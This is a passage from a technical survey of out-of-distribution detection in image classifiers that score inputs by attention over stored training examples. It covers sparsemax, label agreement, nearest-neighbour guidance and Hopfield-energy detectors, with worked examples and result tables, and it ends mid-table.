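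Softmax gives every stored example some weight, however small. With tens of thousands of examples in the memory, these small weights can add up to a large part of the decision. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. ProtoAttend can use it instead of softmax.

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results by zero:

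w_j = max(0, z_j − τ)

The threshold τ is the unique value that makes the weights sum to one. The algorithm sorts the scores from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which 1 + k·z_(k) exceeds the sum of the top k scores, where z_(k) is the k-th largest score. It then sets τ to that sum minus one, divided by k.

For scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the condition holds for k = 2 (2 is more than 1.4) and fails for k = 3 (1.3 is less than 1.5). The threshold is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and the sparsemax weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. If the largest score exceeds the second largest by at least 1, sparsemax gives it all the weight.

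Lowering all three scores by 0.9 leaves the sparsemax weights at 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Martins and Astudillo show that sparsemax weights, like softmax weights, don't change when the same constant is added to every score, so they don't reflect the overall level of similarity either.

An entropy penalty can concentrate the weights further. It adds −λ Σ_j w_j log w_j to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. This term is zero if a single example has all the weight and largest if all the weights are equal. Arık and Pfister measured the effect by counting how many stored examples, starting with the heaviest, account for a given share of the weight, and took the median over test inputs.

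| Dataset | Attention | Accuracy | Examples for 50% | Examples for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 91.69% | 317 | 1,453 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsemax | 91.44% | 5 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsemax with penalty | 91.26% | 2 | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Softmax | 94.42% | 712 | 2,320 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsemax | 94.42% | 4 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsemax with penalty | 94.47% | 1 | 2 |

The same encoder without attention was 91.97% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 94.74% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, so basing the decision on a few examples lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The penalty has to be weak (λ = 0.00008 for CIFAR-10) because a strong one restricts the model to a few examples before the encoder has learned useful features, which lowers accuracy.

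Softmax spreads its weight over surprisingly many images. The memory held 32,768 images, or about 3,300 per class if the random draw was balanced, so on Fashion-MNIST 90% of the weight covered a number of images equal to about 70% of a class. If most of these images belong to one class, their weighted sum is close to a class mean, and the individual matches matter little.

A small study with human raters also suggests that much of what attention captures is class membership. Arık and Pfister showed seven people an animal photograph, the model's prediction and one extra image, and asked how much the extra image helped to explain the prediction. The stored image with the largest attention weight scored 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for a random image of the predicted class and 1.33 for a random image of any class.

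### Why softmax suits the confidence score

When only a few stored examples receive weight, the prediction is easy to explain, but label agreement is a coarse score. If one example has all the weight, label agreement can only be 0 or 1. If three examples share the weight and usually have the same label, most inputs score exactly 1, and no threshold can separate them. Softmax spreads the weight over hundreds of examples, so label agreement can take many more values. Arık and Pfister therefore prefer softmax for deciding which predictions to withhold, and they used it in their OOD tests.

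They also added a term that directly rewards label agreement during training. It subtracts 0.1 times the weight on stored examples that share the input's true label from the loss. This term is usually too weak to train the model from scratch, but it sometimes improved results.

Most of the evidence for label agreement concerns mistakes on ID inputs. On DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopaedia texts in 14 classes, the softmax model misclassified 1.8% of the test texts. Withholding the 3% of predictions with the lowest agreement reduced the error to 0.91%. On handwritten digits, withholding 0.45% of predictions reduced the error from about 0.34% to 0.21%. In both cases a useful share of the errors had low agreement, but many did not. This fits the estimate that agreement averages 0.85 for wrong predictions on Fashion-MNIST. If agreement for wrong predictions were near 0.05 on all these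 datasets, withholding 3% of the DBpedia texts would have removed almost every error.

On digits, label agreement identified errors better than deep k-nearest neighbours did with the same network design. It also did better on CIFAR-10 than trust score, another method that checks whether neighbouring examples support a prediction. An ensemble of four networks was more accurate before withholding any predictions, and withholding them improved its accuracy by about as much.

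### Tests on unfamiliar images

In the first OOD test, Arık and Pfister trained a model on Fashion-MNIST and plotted the share of test images above each level of label agreement. Agreement was lower for rotated clothing images and lower still for images from other datasets. This is the desired order, but they report no AUROC or FPR95 for the test, so it doesn't show how many clothing images a useful threshold would reject.

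A rotated boot is still a boot, so a detector should accept it under the *OpenOOD* rule. But classification accuracy fell sharply on these rotated images, so a user might well want a warning. Label agreement responds both to new classes and to changes in appearance such as rotation, and does not distinguish between them.

The second test used CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of house numbers as OOD. The AUROC was 0.838, which Arık and Pfister describe as on par with the best methods of the time. It is unclear which detection score they used. The surrounding text is about label agreement, but they write that they computed the result "using the method from" Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose detector scores an input by its largest class probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed the evaluation with AUROC, so the phrase could refer to their score or only to their evaluation. If it refers to the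 score, the test measured the confidence of a classifier trained with attention and is not evidence about label agreement.

ProtoAttend's result is unimpressive on either reading. Hein and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.85 on the same pair of datasets using the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier. The networks differ, so the small gap means little, but ProtoAttend has no visible advantage. Lee and colleagues' combined Mahalanobis detector had already flagged 96% of the house-number images at the usual 95% threshold.

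The formula implies that label agreement should work when an unfamiliar input produces a query close to zero. All its similarity scores are then close to zero, so softmax spreads the weight almost evenly, and agreement falls to the predicted class's share of the memory, or about 0.1 with ten balanced classes. Agreement also falls if the input partly resembles examples of several classes. But agreement is high if the best matches share a label, even when they are poor matches, and the same is true of credibility in deep k-nearest neighbours.

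The composition of the memory matters for the same reason. Arık and Pfister also trained ProtoAttend on skin images, 13,511 benign and 1,611 showing melanoma. In a memory with those proportions, attention spread evenly over the images would give every "benign" prediction an agreement of 0.89. They reduced the share of benign images to 60% in both the memory and training, which lowers that agreement to 0.6.

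### Training cost and noisy labels

Learning the weights makes training much slower. The memory can't be computed once in advance, because the encoder changes at every step. For CIFAR-10, each step processes 1,024 stored images as well as a batch of 128 inputs, and the gradients pass through all of them. Training took 4.45 times as long as it did for the ordinary classifier.

After training, the encoder is fixed, so the keys and values need computing only once, and the model can use a much larger memory of 32,768 images. Each key has only 16 numbers, so comparing a query with all the keys takes about 524,000 multiplications. Arık and Pfister report that attention takes under 0.6 million operations per image. The keys take up about 2 MB at four bytes per number. Calculating label agreement requires only the keys, the labels and the prediction, so a detector that takes its prediction from α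 = 0 could do without the stored values.

Increasing the number of examples from 1,024 to 32,768 affects some scores more than others. If every class grows by the same factor, the share of weight on each class stays roughly the same, and so does label agreement. The largest weight shrinks because attention is spread over more examples.

Sparse attention also made the classifier more robust to wrong labels. Arık and Pfister replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random wrong ones. They then compared ProtoAttend, using sparsemax and the entropy penalty, with the ordinary classifier and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

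| Wrong labels | Ordinary classifier | Dropout | ProtoAttend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77.47% | 78.99% | 80.04% |
| 60% | 71.27% | 72.15% | 74.67% |
| 80% | 57.02% | 56.76% | 60.50% |

The gain over the ordinary classifier was about 3 percentage points at every noise level, and the best penalty was stronger when more labels were wrong. These classification results don't imply that label agreement still works when labels are noisy. If 40% of the labels in the memory are wrong and attention is spread evenly over images that truly belong to the right class, only about 60% of the weight will fall on images with the right label. A familiar input then scores 0.6 instead of 1, which is closer to the score of an OOD input.

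### Memory Wrap

*Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) attaches a similar memory to image classifiers, mainly to improve accuracy when training data are scarce. It replaces a network's last layer and has no separate query, key and value layers. It computes the cosine similarity between the input's feature vector and those of 100 random training images, turns the similarities into weights with sparsemax, and uses these weights to sum the training images' feature vectors. A small network then predicts the class from the input's feature vector concatenated with this weighted sum.

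The memory improved accuracy most when there were few training images. With 1,000 training images of house numbers, adding the memory raised MobileNet-v2's average accuracy from 42.7% to 66.9%. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.3%. With the full training sets, accuracy was mostly about the same with or without the memory.

La Rosa and colleagues took it as a sign of uncertainty when the model assigned the input and the stored image with the largest weight to different classes. Unlike label agreement, this check considers only one stored image and uses the model's prediction for that image instead of its true label. When the two predictions differed, the model was often wrong about the input. With 5,000 training images, its accuracy in such cases was 45.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.3% overall. On house numbers it was 49.0%, compared with 88.7% overall.

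On CIFAR-10, the stored image with the most weight was in the predicted class for 88.5% of inputs, so a rule that flags mismatches would flag about 11.5%. From these figures, accuracy on the inputs it doesn't flag is about 79%. The flagged predictions are unreliable, but the rule misses most of the model's errors. Of every 100 inputs, roughly 6 are errors it flags and 18 are errors it misses.

All of these inputs belonged to known classes, so the experiments support using disagreement to warn of mistakes but don't show whether it helps detect OOD inputs. A memory of 100 random images would also be a poor basis for judging whether an input is unfamiliar, because it holds about ten images per class, and an unusual cat may not closely match any of ten cats.

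The retrieved images can also reveal bias in the encoder. In one example, the heavily weighted images were similar to the input in colour but showed objects of different shapes, which suggests that the encoder was relying on colour. La Rosa and colleagues warn that a memory based on similarity could amplify such a bias. A detector with this kind of bias would find many close matches for an unknown object on a familiar background.

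### Distances to one example per class

Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method*, kept the comparison with training examples but left out attention over them. Their method, PB&J, compares an input with one training example from each class. It computes the Euclidean distance d_i between the input's feature vector and that of the example from class i, and converts it into a closeness score:

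m_i = log[(d_i² + 1) / (d_i² + 10⁻¹⁰)]

The closeness score is about 4.6 at a distance of 0.1, 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 10. A learned matrix, with no constant term, turns the closeness scores into logits, and a softmax over the classes gives the prediction. During training, the examples for each class are drawn at random from the current batch where possible. Their feature vectors are already available, so training takes about as long as it does for an ordinary network.

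PB&J does not normalise the closeness scores over the stored examples. When an input is far from all of them, its scores approach zero, so PB&J avoids overconfidence on such inputs in the same way as the RBF network described earlier.

After training, PB&J offers two measures of uncertainty. For the first, the model draws one random example from each class, makes a prediction, and repeats this 100 times with new draws. The confidence is the share of draws that produce the most common prediction. For one difficult picture of a coat, the predictions were split between "coat" and "shirt", depending on which coat and which shirt were drawn. For a clear picture of an ankle boot, all 100 predictions were correct.

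This confidence resembles label agreement and has the same weakness. An unfamiliar input that is slightly closer to boots than to anything else can get the label "boot" in every draw.

Sit and colleagues used the second measure for OOD detection. It replaces the random examples with the mean feature vector of each class and takes the closeness score of the nearest mean, which does keep the level of similarity. With handwritten digits as ID and clothing as OOD, the AUROC was 0.992, against 0.984 for the softmax confidence of an ordinary network. With the datasets swapped, the scores were 0.951 and 0.843. DUQ, an earlier RBF network that also measures the distance to class centres, reached 0.955 on the second task.

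Clothing and digits are easy to tell apart, and Sit and colleagues call their OOD tests preliminary. They also trained a CIFAR-10 model, with 95.0% accuracy, but give no OOD results for it. PB&J changes both the training and the score, so the comparison with an ordinary network doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using distance. Sit and colleagues also didn't report how the sampled confidence performs on OOD inputs, which would have allowed a direct comparison of agreement and distance within one model.

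## Turning weights and similarities into a score

With 50,000 stored examples, each new input has 50,000 similarities and 50,000 attention weights. The detector has to combine them into a single score that it can compare with its threshold. At least six ways of doing this are common, and they often differ in which inputs they score as familiar.

### Six candidate signals

Let s_i be the query's similarity score with stored example i, and w_i the attention weight of that example. The usual measures of weight concentration are the largest weight and the entropy, −Σ_i w_i log w_i, which ProtoAttend's penalty reduces. The entropy equals log n if n examples share the weight equally, so two equally weighted examples give 0.69. Label agreement, ProtoAttend's score, also uses the labels.

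The other three signals use the similarity scores directly. They are the highest similarity, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and the total similarity:

T = (1/β) log Σ_i exp(β s_i)

*Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) describes this function as a soft approximation to the maximum. As β grows, T approaches the highest similarity. At a moderate β, T also rises with the number of close matches, by up to (log n)/β.

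| Signal | What it measures | Unfamiliar inputs it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | The lead of the closest example over the rest | Inputs far from everything, but less far from one example |
| Entropy of the weights | How many examples share the weight | Inputs far from everything, but less far from a few examples |
| Label agreement | Whether the weight falls on the predicted class | Inputs whose best matches are poor but share a label |
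| Highest similarity | How close the best match is | Inputs that resemble one odd or mislabelled example |
| k-th neighbour distance | Whether at least k examples are close | Inputs in a narrow gap between known classes |
| Total similarity | How close the matches are, and how many there are | Inputs that moderately resemble a great many examples |

None of the six helps if the encoder gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a known class.

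### What the softmax discards

Adding the same constant c to every similarity score leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the common factor exp(βc) cancels when each term is divided by the sum. Total similarity is computed without this division, so it rises by exactly c.

Suppose the memory holds two cats and two dogs, all feature vectors have length 1, and β = 10. The table compares four inputs.

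| Input | Similarities (cat, cat, dog, dog) | Largest weight | Entropy | Label agreement | Second-neighbour distance | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Something unfamiliar | 0.2, 0.1, −0.6, −0.7 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.23 |
| A cat close to both stored cats | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
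| Something between cat and dog | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Each of the unfamiliar input's similarities is 0.7 lower than the first cat's. Both therefore have weights of about 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0, and any score computed from the weights and labels alone is the same for both. The highest similarity is 0.9 for the cat and 0.2 for the unfamiliar input, and their total similarities are 0.93 and 0.23 respectively.

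Stored vectors of length 1 can all become less similar to a query by the same amount if they have equal components along some direction. Suppose each stored vector has a component of 0.59 along that direction, the cat's query also has 0.59, and the unfamiliar query has −0.59. The shared component then adds 0.35 to each of the cat's similarities and subtracts 0.35 from each of the unfamiliar input's. If the two queries are otherwise identical, every similarity differs by 0.7. Many image encoders produce only non-negative features, which rules out negative similarities, but a smaller shift has the same effect on the weights.

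### Familiar inputs can have scattered weights

The third row of the table shows a different problem. This cat closely matches both stored cats, so they share the weight, and the largest weight is only 0.50. A detector that used concentrated weights as a sign of familiarity would rate this cat as less familiar than the unfamiliar input.

The reason follows from the definitions:

log max_i w_i = β (max_i s_i − T)

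This is the relation between softmax confidence and energy, with stored examples in place of classes. Liu and colleagues point out that, for classes, both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels some useful information. With a memory, the effect can be worse than cancellation, because a typical input may have far more close matches than a classifier has classes.

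Suppose the memory holds 50,000 examples and β = 10. A typical cat has a similarity of 0.9 to 1,000 stored cats and 0 to everything else, so its largest weight is about 0.001. An odd input has a similarity of 0.6 to one stored example and 0 to the rest, so its largest weight is about 0.008. Measured by the largest weight, the odd input's weights are eight times as concentrated, even though it resembles only one stored example and resembles it less closely than the cat resembles its matches.

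Real attention weights can be scattered too, as ProtoAttend's softmax weights were on ID inputs. In other uses of attention, it is also uncertain whether concentrated or scattered weights indicate a problem. *DeCoDrift* (2026), a paper on outlining objects in images, measures the entropy of attention over image positions and concludes that it has "no universally correct direction". Concentrated attention can mean that the model has found the right object or the wrong one, and scattered attention can mean that the model is uncertain or that it is using context sensibly.

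A designer would need examples of OOD inputs to check which direction holds for a particular memory, and the answer might differ for other kinds of OOD input.

### Distant queries

Some methods compute the weights from squared distances, with w_i proportional to exp(−β‖q − k_i‖²). This looks safer than a dot product, since the exponentials all approach zero as the query q moves away from the stored vectors k_i. Expanding the square shows why it isn't:

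‖q − k_i‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q·k_i + ‖k_i‖²

The first term, ‖q‖², makes all the distances large when the query is far away, but it is the same for every stored example, so the softmax cancels it. The middle term remains, and its differences between stored examples grow in proportion to the query's length. As the query moves farther out in almost any direction, one example eventually gets all the weight.

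For example, suppose two stored examples lie on a line at positions 0 and 1, and β = 1. A query at position 1 matches the second example exactly, and that example's weight is 0.73. For a query at position 2, the same example's weight rises to 0.95. At position 10, nine units from the nearest example, the weight differs from 1 by less than one part in a hundred million. A perfect match therefore has less concentrated weights than a query that matches nothing. The plain sum of the exponentials falls from 1.37 at position 1 to practically zero at position 10, which is what detection requires.

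*SSA* (2025) describes a similar saturation inside language models. Inputs of large magnitude make attention collapse onto a single token (a word or part of a word), whether or not that token is relevant to the task.

### The size of the memory

Scaling all vectors to length 1 prevents this collapse, because similarity scores then stay between −1 and 1. But in a large memory, this limited range keeps every weight small. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if a softmax's inputs all lie within a range of width δ, no weight among n items can exceed e^δ/n, which tends to zero as n grows.

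For vectors of length 1, the range is 2β wide. With β = 4 and 50,000 stored examples, the bound is e⁸/50,000, or 0.060. The exact maximum is slightly lower:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 49,999 e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.056

Even this value requires a query that matches one stored vector perfectly and points in the opposite direction from the other 49,999. A similarity of 0 to the others is more realistic, and it gives the perfect match a weight of only 0.0011. In a memory of 500 examples, the same match would have a weight of 0.099, about ninety times as much.

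Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log n, doesn't fully correct for the number of stored examples, though it is commonly used to compare attention over different numbers of items. In the same example, the normalised entropy is 0.95 with 500 stored examples and above 0.999 with 50,000. A threshold on concentration therefore applies only to the memory it was set for. The ranking of inputs is less sensitive to memory size. For example, if every stored example were duplicated, each input's largest weight would halve and the ranking would stay the same.

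Veličković and colleagues also observed the dispersion in practice. They trained a small network with one attention operation to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. On sets of that size, the attention weights were concentrated on the right item. As they repeatedly doubled the set size, the weights became more equal.

A larger β counteracts the dispersion. β must be about log n for a perfect match to get half the weight when all other similarities are 0, which is 6.2 for 500 examples and 10.8 for 50,000. Veličković and colleagues propose adjusting the temperature when the model is in use, but warn against putting all the weight on the highest-scoring item, because it may be the wrong one.

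### Where the weights do help

Attention weights are better suited to showing which known classes an input resembles, and whether it resembles more than one. In the last row of the cat-and-dog table, the label agreement of 0.50 clearly marks the input as ambiguous. The input's total similarity of 0.74 is much closer to the cats' than to the unfamiliar input's.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. They added ambiguous digits, each with several plausible labels, to a dataset of handwritten digits and used photographs of clothing as the OOD inputs. They scored each input by the entropy of the classifier's probabilities and by the density of training features around it, which they estimated by fitting a normal distribution to each class's features.

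Entropy separated ambiguous digits from clear ones, but clothing images could have any entropy. The same OOD input could even have low entropy in one network and high entropy in another trained on the same data. Density separated clothing from digits but didn't distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones. Adding training data raised density but left entropy roughly the same, as one would expect if low density reflects a lack of similar examples and high entropy reflects ambiguity that more examples can't resolve.

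The density worked only with suitable features. In two older network designs, clothing and digits overlapped in feature space, so their densities overlapped too. Clothing and digits separated in a residual network trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. When this kind of network was trained on CIFAR-10, density had an AUROC of 97.9% on house numbers and 91.3% on CIFAR-100, averaged over 25 runs. On the same datasets, the softmax entropy of a network without spectral normalisation had AUROCs of 94.4% and 89.4%. The two methods differ in both network and score, so the gain can't be attributed to density alone.

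These experiments used class probabilities rather than attention over stored examples. Label agreement is also a class probability, computed from the memory, so it should have the same strengths and weaknesses. Entropy over individual examples is a poorer measure of ambiguity, since it is also high for a typical input with many matches in one class. Adding up the weights within each class before computing the entropy avoids this. The cat close to both stored cats then has an entropy of almost 0, and the input between cat and dog has an entropy of 0.69.

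A distance-based score can fail in the opposite way. Mukhoti and colleagues note that in DUQ, the RBF network with one centre per class, an ambiguous input lies between two centres and appears far from both, so it scores about the same as an input that resembles no class. A memory of individual examples is less prone to this if some of those examples are ambiguous.

### Adding agreement and density

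Since agreement and similarity detect different problems, several methods combine them. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, derive a sum of the two from the probability that a prediction is wrong. Their method, NUQ, usually weights stored examples by a Gaussian function of distance and divides by the total, which gives the squared-distance weights described above. The weight on class c is the estimated probability p̂_c of that class. The uncertainty is

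U = (1 − max_c p̂_c) + 2√(2/π) · τ, with τ² = C σ² / (N p̂(x))

The first part is one minus the label agreement, if the prediction is the class with the most weight. The second part estimates how far the class probabilities may be from their true values, and it grows as the density p̂(x) of training examples around the input falls. N is the number of training examples, C is a constant that depends on the weighting function, and σ² is the largest value of p̂_c(1 − p̂_c) over the classes.

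However, σ² is zero when all the weight falls on one class. For speed, NUQ uses only the K nearest stored examples, so if an unfamiliar input's K nearest examples share a label, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, no matter how low the density is. Label agreement also fails to detect such an input, so using the density on its own would be safer for OOD detection.

*Neural Relation Graph* (2023) combines the similarity of two training examples with their assigned labels to find wrong labels and outliers in a dataset. Removing such examples from the memory would mainly help scores based on the highest similarity, because a single bad example can distort them.

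### Nearest neighbour guidance

A detector can take class information from the classifier's own score and use the stored examples only to measure similarity. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. A fox falls between the two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low. Its distance to the nearest cats and dogs may be small, so a nearest-neighbour detector tends to accept it. For an input far from both classes, the distance is large, but the classifier may be overconfident.

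Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the two kinds of score:

S(x) = S_base(x) · G(x), with G(x) = (1/k) Σ s_i · sim(z_i, z)

S_base is normally the negative energy of the classifier's logits, and here s_i is the same quantity for stored example i. The similarity is the cosine similarity between the feature vectors. The sum covers the k stored examples with the largest product of s_i and similarity, so the method favours neighbours that the classifier recognises clearly. The method doesn't apply a softmax, so the score still reflects how similar the neighbours are to the input.

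For example, let k = 2 and suppose the chosen neighbours have negative energies of 12 and 10. If their similarities to the query are 0.8 and 0.7, G is the average of 9.6 and 7, or 8.3. A query with a negative energy of 10 then scores 83. Another query with the same negative energy but similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 17.

Park and colleagues stored a random 1% of the training images and set k to 10. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over five OOD datasets.

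| Training set and network | Energy | Nearest neighbours | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.0% | 42.7% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 88.7% | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 38.4% | 54.5% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet, RegNet | 24.7% | 31.3% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 66.3% | 70.1% | 64.6% |

NNGuide had a lower FPR95 than either of its components in all five cases, though the improvement on CIFAR-100 was small. When Park and colleagues replaced the ImageNet test images with a newer set of photographs of the same classes, NNGuide's FPR95 with ResNet-50 rose only to 30.8%, compared with 44.7% for energy.

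The gain doesn't come from multiplication alone. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Park and colleagues took the method apart:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Average similarity to k neighbours | 44.0% |
| Energy multiplied by the ordinary nearest-neighbour score | 33.5% |
| Energy plus the ordinary nearest-neighbour score | 34.0% |
| NNGuide without the factor s_i | 36.2% |
| G(x) alone | 30.3% |
| Full NNGuide | 27.8% |

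Weighting the neighbours by their own energy made the largest difference, lowering the FPR95 of the average similarity from 44.0% to 30.3% even without the new input's energy. Multiplying by the new input's energy then lowered it by another 2.5 percentage points. Taking the larger or the smaller of the two ordinary scores gave almost exactly the same result as using one score alone, probably because their scales differed so much that the same one was always chosen.

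NNGuide reduces overconfidence on distant inputs but doesn't eliminate it. Park and colleagues prove that the score is at most zero if the query's distance to every stored vector is at least 2. But 2 is the largest possible distance between vectors of length 1, so the query would have to point in exactly the opposite direction from every stored vector. Cosine similarity also ignores length. If scaling up an input keeps increasing its negative energy while its features settle into a fixed direction, G stays the same and the product keeps growing, unless the similarities are zero or negative.

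The method also depends on a good classifier. Its results closely followed those of the base score, and guiding a score that already measured distance did not consistently improve it.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison of 22 scores supports the idea behind NNGuide that classifier outputs and feature similarity are useful for different kinds of OOD images, at least for convolutional networks. Scores based on class probabilities were best at catching misclassified ID images. For near OOD images, energy and the largest logit performed best, and NNGuide was often among the top scores. As the OOD images became less similar to the training data, scores based on the geometry of the features, including NNGuide, became the most effective.

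Fine-tuned vision transformers were an exception to this pattern. For these models, some of the best scores measured how much of an input's feature vector lay outside the main directions of variation in the training features. None of the 22 scores used attention weights over stored examples, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about concentration and label agreement.

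## Scoring by total similarity: the Hopfield energy

Total similarity preserves how closely an input resembles the stored examples overall, which is information that attention weights lose. Its negative is the main term of an energy function from the theory of associative memory, where attention is the step that retrieves a stored item. The theory explains how total similarity relates to the attention weights, and several detectors use the energy as their score.

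### Retrieval by attention

A Hopfield network, a model of memory from the 1980s, stores a set of patterns. Given a damaged or incomplete pattern as a query, it adjusts the query step by step until it settles, ideally on the stored pattern that the query most resembles. The adjustments lower a quantity called the energy, which has low points at the stored patterns. Classic Hopfield networks handle only binary patterns and can store only about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or about 70 for 512 neurons.

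Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a modern Hopfield network for real-valued vectors. The number of random patterns it can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a query q and n stored vectors k_i, its energy is

E(q) = −T(q) + ½‖q‖² + (log n)/β + ½M²

T is the total similarity and M is the length of the longest stored vector. The last two terms are constants, and ½‖q‖² keeps the query from growing without limit. If all vectors have length 1, the formula reduces to E = 1 + (log n)/β − T, so a low energy means a high total similarity. In the earlier example with two stored cats and two stored dogs, the first cat has an energy of 0.21 and the unfamiliar input 0.91.

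The gradient of T gives the direction in which to move the query to raise its total similarity fastest:

∂T/∂q = Σ_i exp(β q·k_i) k_i / Σ_j exp(β q·k_j) = Σ_i w_i k_i

The weighted sum Σ_i w_i k_i is the output of attention when the stored vectors serve as both keys and values. The gradient of the whole energy is q − Σ_i w_i k_i, so replacing the query with the attention output is one step of gradient descent with step size 1. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that when this step is repeated, the energy converges to its value at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

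The derivative of total similarity T with respect to a single similarity score s_i is the attention weight w_i. Adding the same positive constant to every score raises T but leaves the weights unchanged, so the weights don't capture the overall level of similarity.

The query's final position depends on how well separated the stored vectors are. If one vector differs clearly from the rest, a nearby query usually moves very close to it in a single step. If several resemble one another, the query settles near their mean, and if none stands out, it settles near the mean of the whole memory. Training images of one class tend to have similar features, so retrieval from a detector's memory will often produce something like a class mean instead of the features of a particular image.

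### Total similarity as an estimate of density

For vectors of length 1, total similarity also has a statistical meaning. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every stored example and averages the curves. With m-dimensional Gaussian curves whose variance is 1/β in every direction, the estimate is

p̂(q) = (1/n) (β/2π)^(m/2) Σ_i exp(−(β/2)‖q − k_i‖²)

Since ‖q − k_i‖² = 2 − 2 q·k_i, each exponential equals e^(−β) exp(β q·k_i). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

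T(q) = (1/β) log p̂(q) + 1 + (log n)/β − (m/2β) log(β/2π)

Only the first term depends on the query, so total similarity and estimated density rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. Hofmann and colleagues use the same Gaussian model to justify Hopfield Boosting, which trains an encoder with this energy and auxiliary outliers.

The inverse temperature β sets the width of the curves, whose standard deviation is 0.32 at β = 10 and 0.1 at β = 100. The optimality argument for nearest-neighbour distance also applies to T. If OOD features are spread evenly, a threshold on T makes the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is ID.

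However, p̂ is a density of feature vectors, whereas Hofmann and colleagues define an input as OOD if its density under the distribution of ID inputs is below some small value. The density of an input's features can be a poor guide to the density of the input itself. If the encoder maps a house number into a region full of CIFAR-10 trucks, the feature density there is high, so even a perfect estimate of it would miss the house number. Retraining the encoder can also spread out or compress parts of the feature space, which changes an image's estimated density even though the image is as common as before. A value of T is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and values from different encoders aren't comparable.

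Density also depends on how common each class is. Suppose one class has a tenth as many stored examples as another, and inputs from both match their own class equally well. At β = 10, T is lower for the rare class by (log 10)/10, or 0.23, which is enough to cause false alarms. At β = 100 the difference is only 0.02.

The derivation requires queries of length 1, and the ½‖q‖² term becomes important when they have other lengths. If the stored vectors have length 1 but the query can have any length, the energy becomes

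E(q) = (log n)/β − (1/β) log Σ_i exp(−(β/2)‖q − k_i‖²)

This energy rises as the query moves away from the stored examples, as it should for unfamiliar inputs. Without the ½‖q‖² term, the score would depend only on dot products, which double when the query doubles in length. A query pointing roughly towards the stored examples would look more familiar the longer it was.

### Hopfield energy and SHE as detectors

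In *Out-of-Distribution Detection based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization…*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023) used the energy to build two detectors for a trained classifier. Both start from the penultimate-layer features of the training images and the class c that the classifier predicts for the new input.

The Hopfield energy detector computes total similarity over the stored examples of class c only. *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks* (Moriai, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives its formula, which omits ½‖q‖² and does not scale the vectors to length 1. Longer feature vectors therefore tend to score as more familiar, although length is an unreliable signal.

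Restricting the memory to one class adds some label information to the score, so an input whose score comes from several classes counts as less familiar. In the cat-and-dog example, the input with a similarity of 0.6 to all four stored animals has a total similarity of 0.74 over the whole memory but 0.67 over the cats alone. The first cat scores 0.93 either way.

The other detector, SHE (simplified Hopfield energy), stores only the mean feature vector m_c of each class, which makes ten vectors for CIFAR-10. Its score is the dot product q·m_c, so it has no β to tune. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she*, from the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, computes each mean only from the training examples that the classifier gets right.

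SHE follows from the Hopfield energy when β is small. For the n_c stored examples of class c,

(1/β) log[(1/n_c) Σ_i exp(β s_i)] ≈ s̄ + (β/2) Var(s_i)

The mean similarity s̄ equals q·m_c, which is SHE's score. Averaging discards the variance term and all later terms, so SHE can give the same score to a query that closely matches some examples of a class and one that moderately resembles all of them. As β grows, the left-hand side moves from SHE's score towards the highest similarity.

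The earlier example of a class with two equal groups of features, 60 degrees apart, shows when this matters. A genuine example matches one group exactly and has a similarity of 0.5 to the other. An unfamiliar input halfway between the groups has a similarity of 0.87 to both. The table gives the left-hand side of the formula for both inputs.

| Score | Genuine example | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
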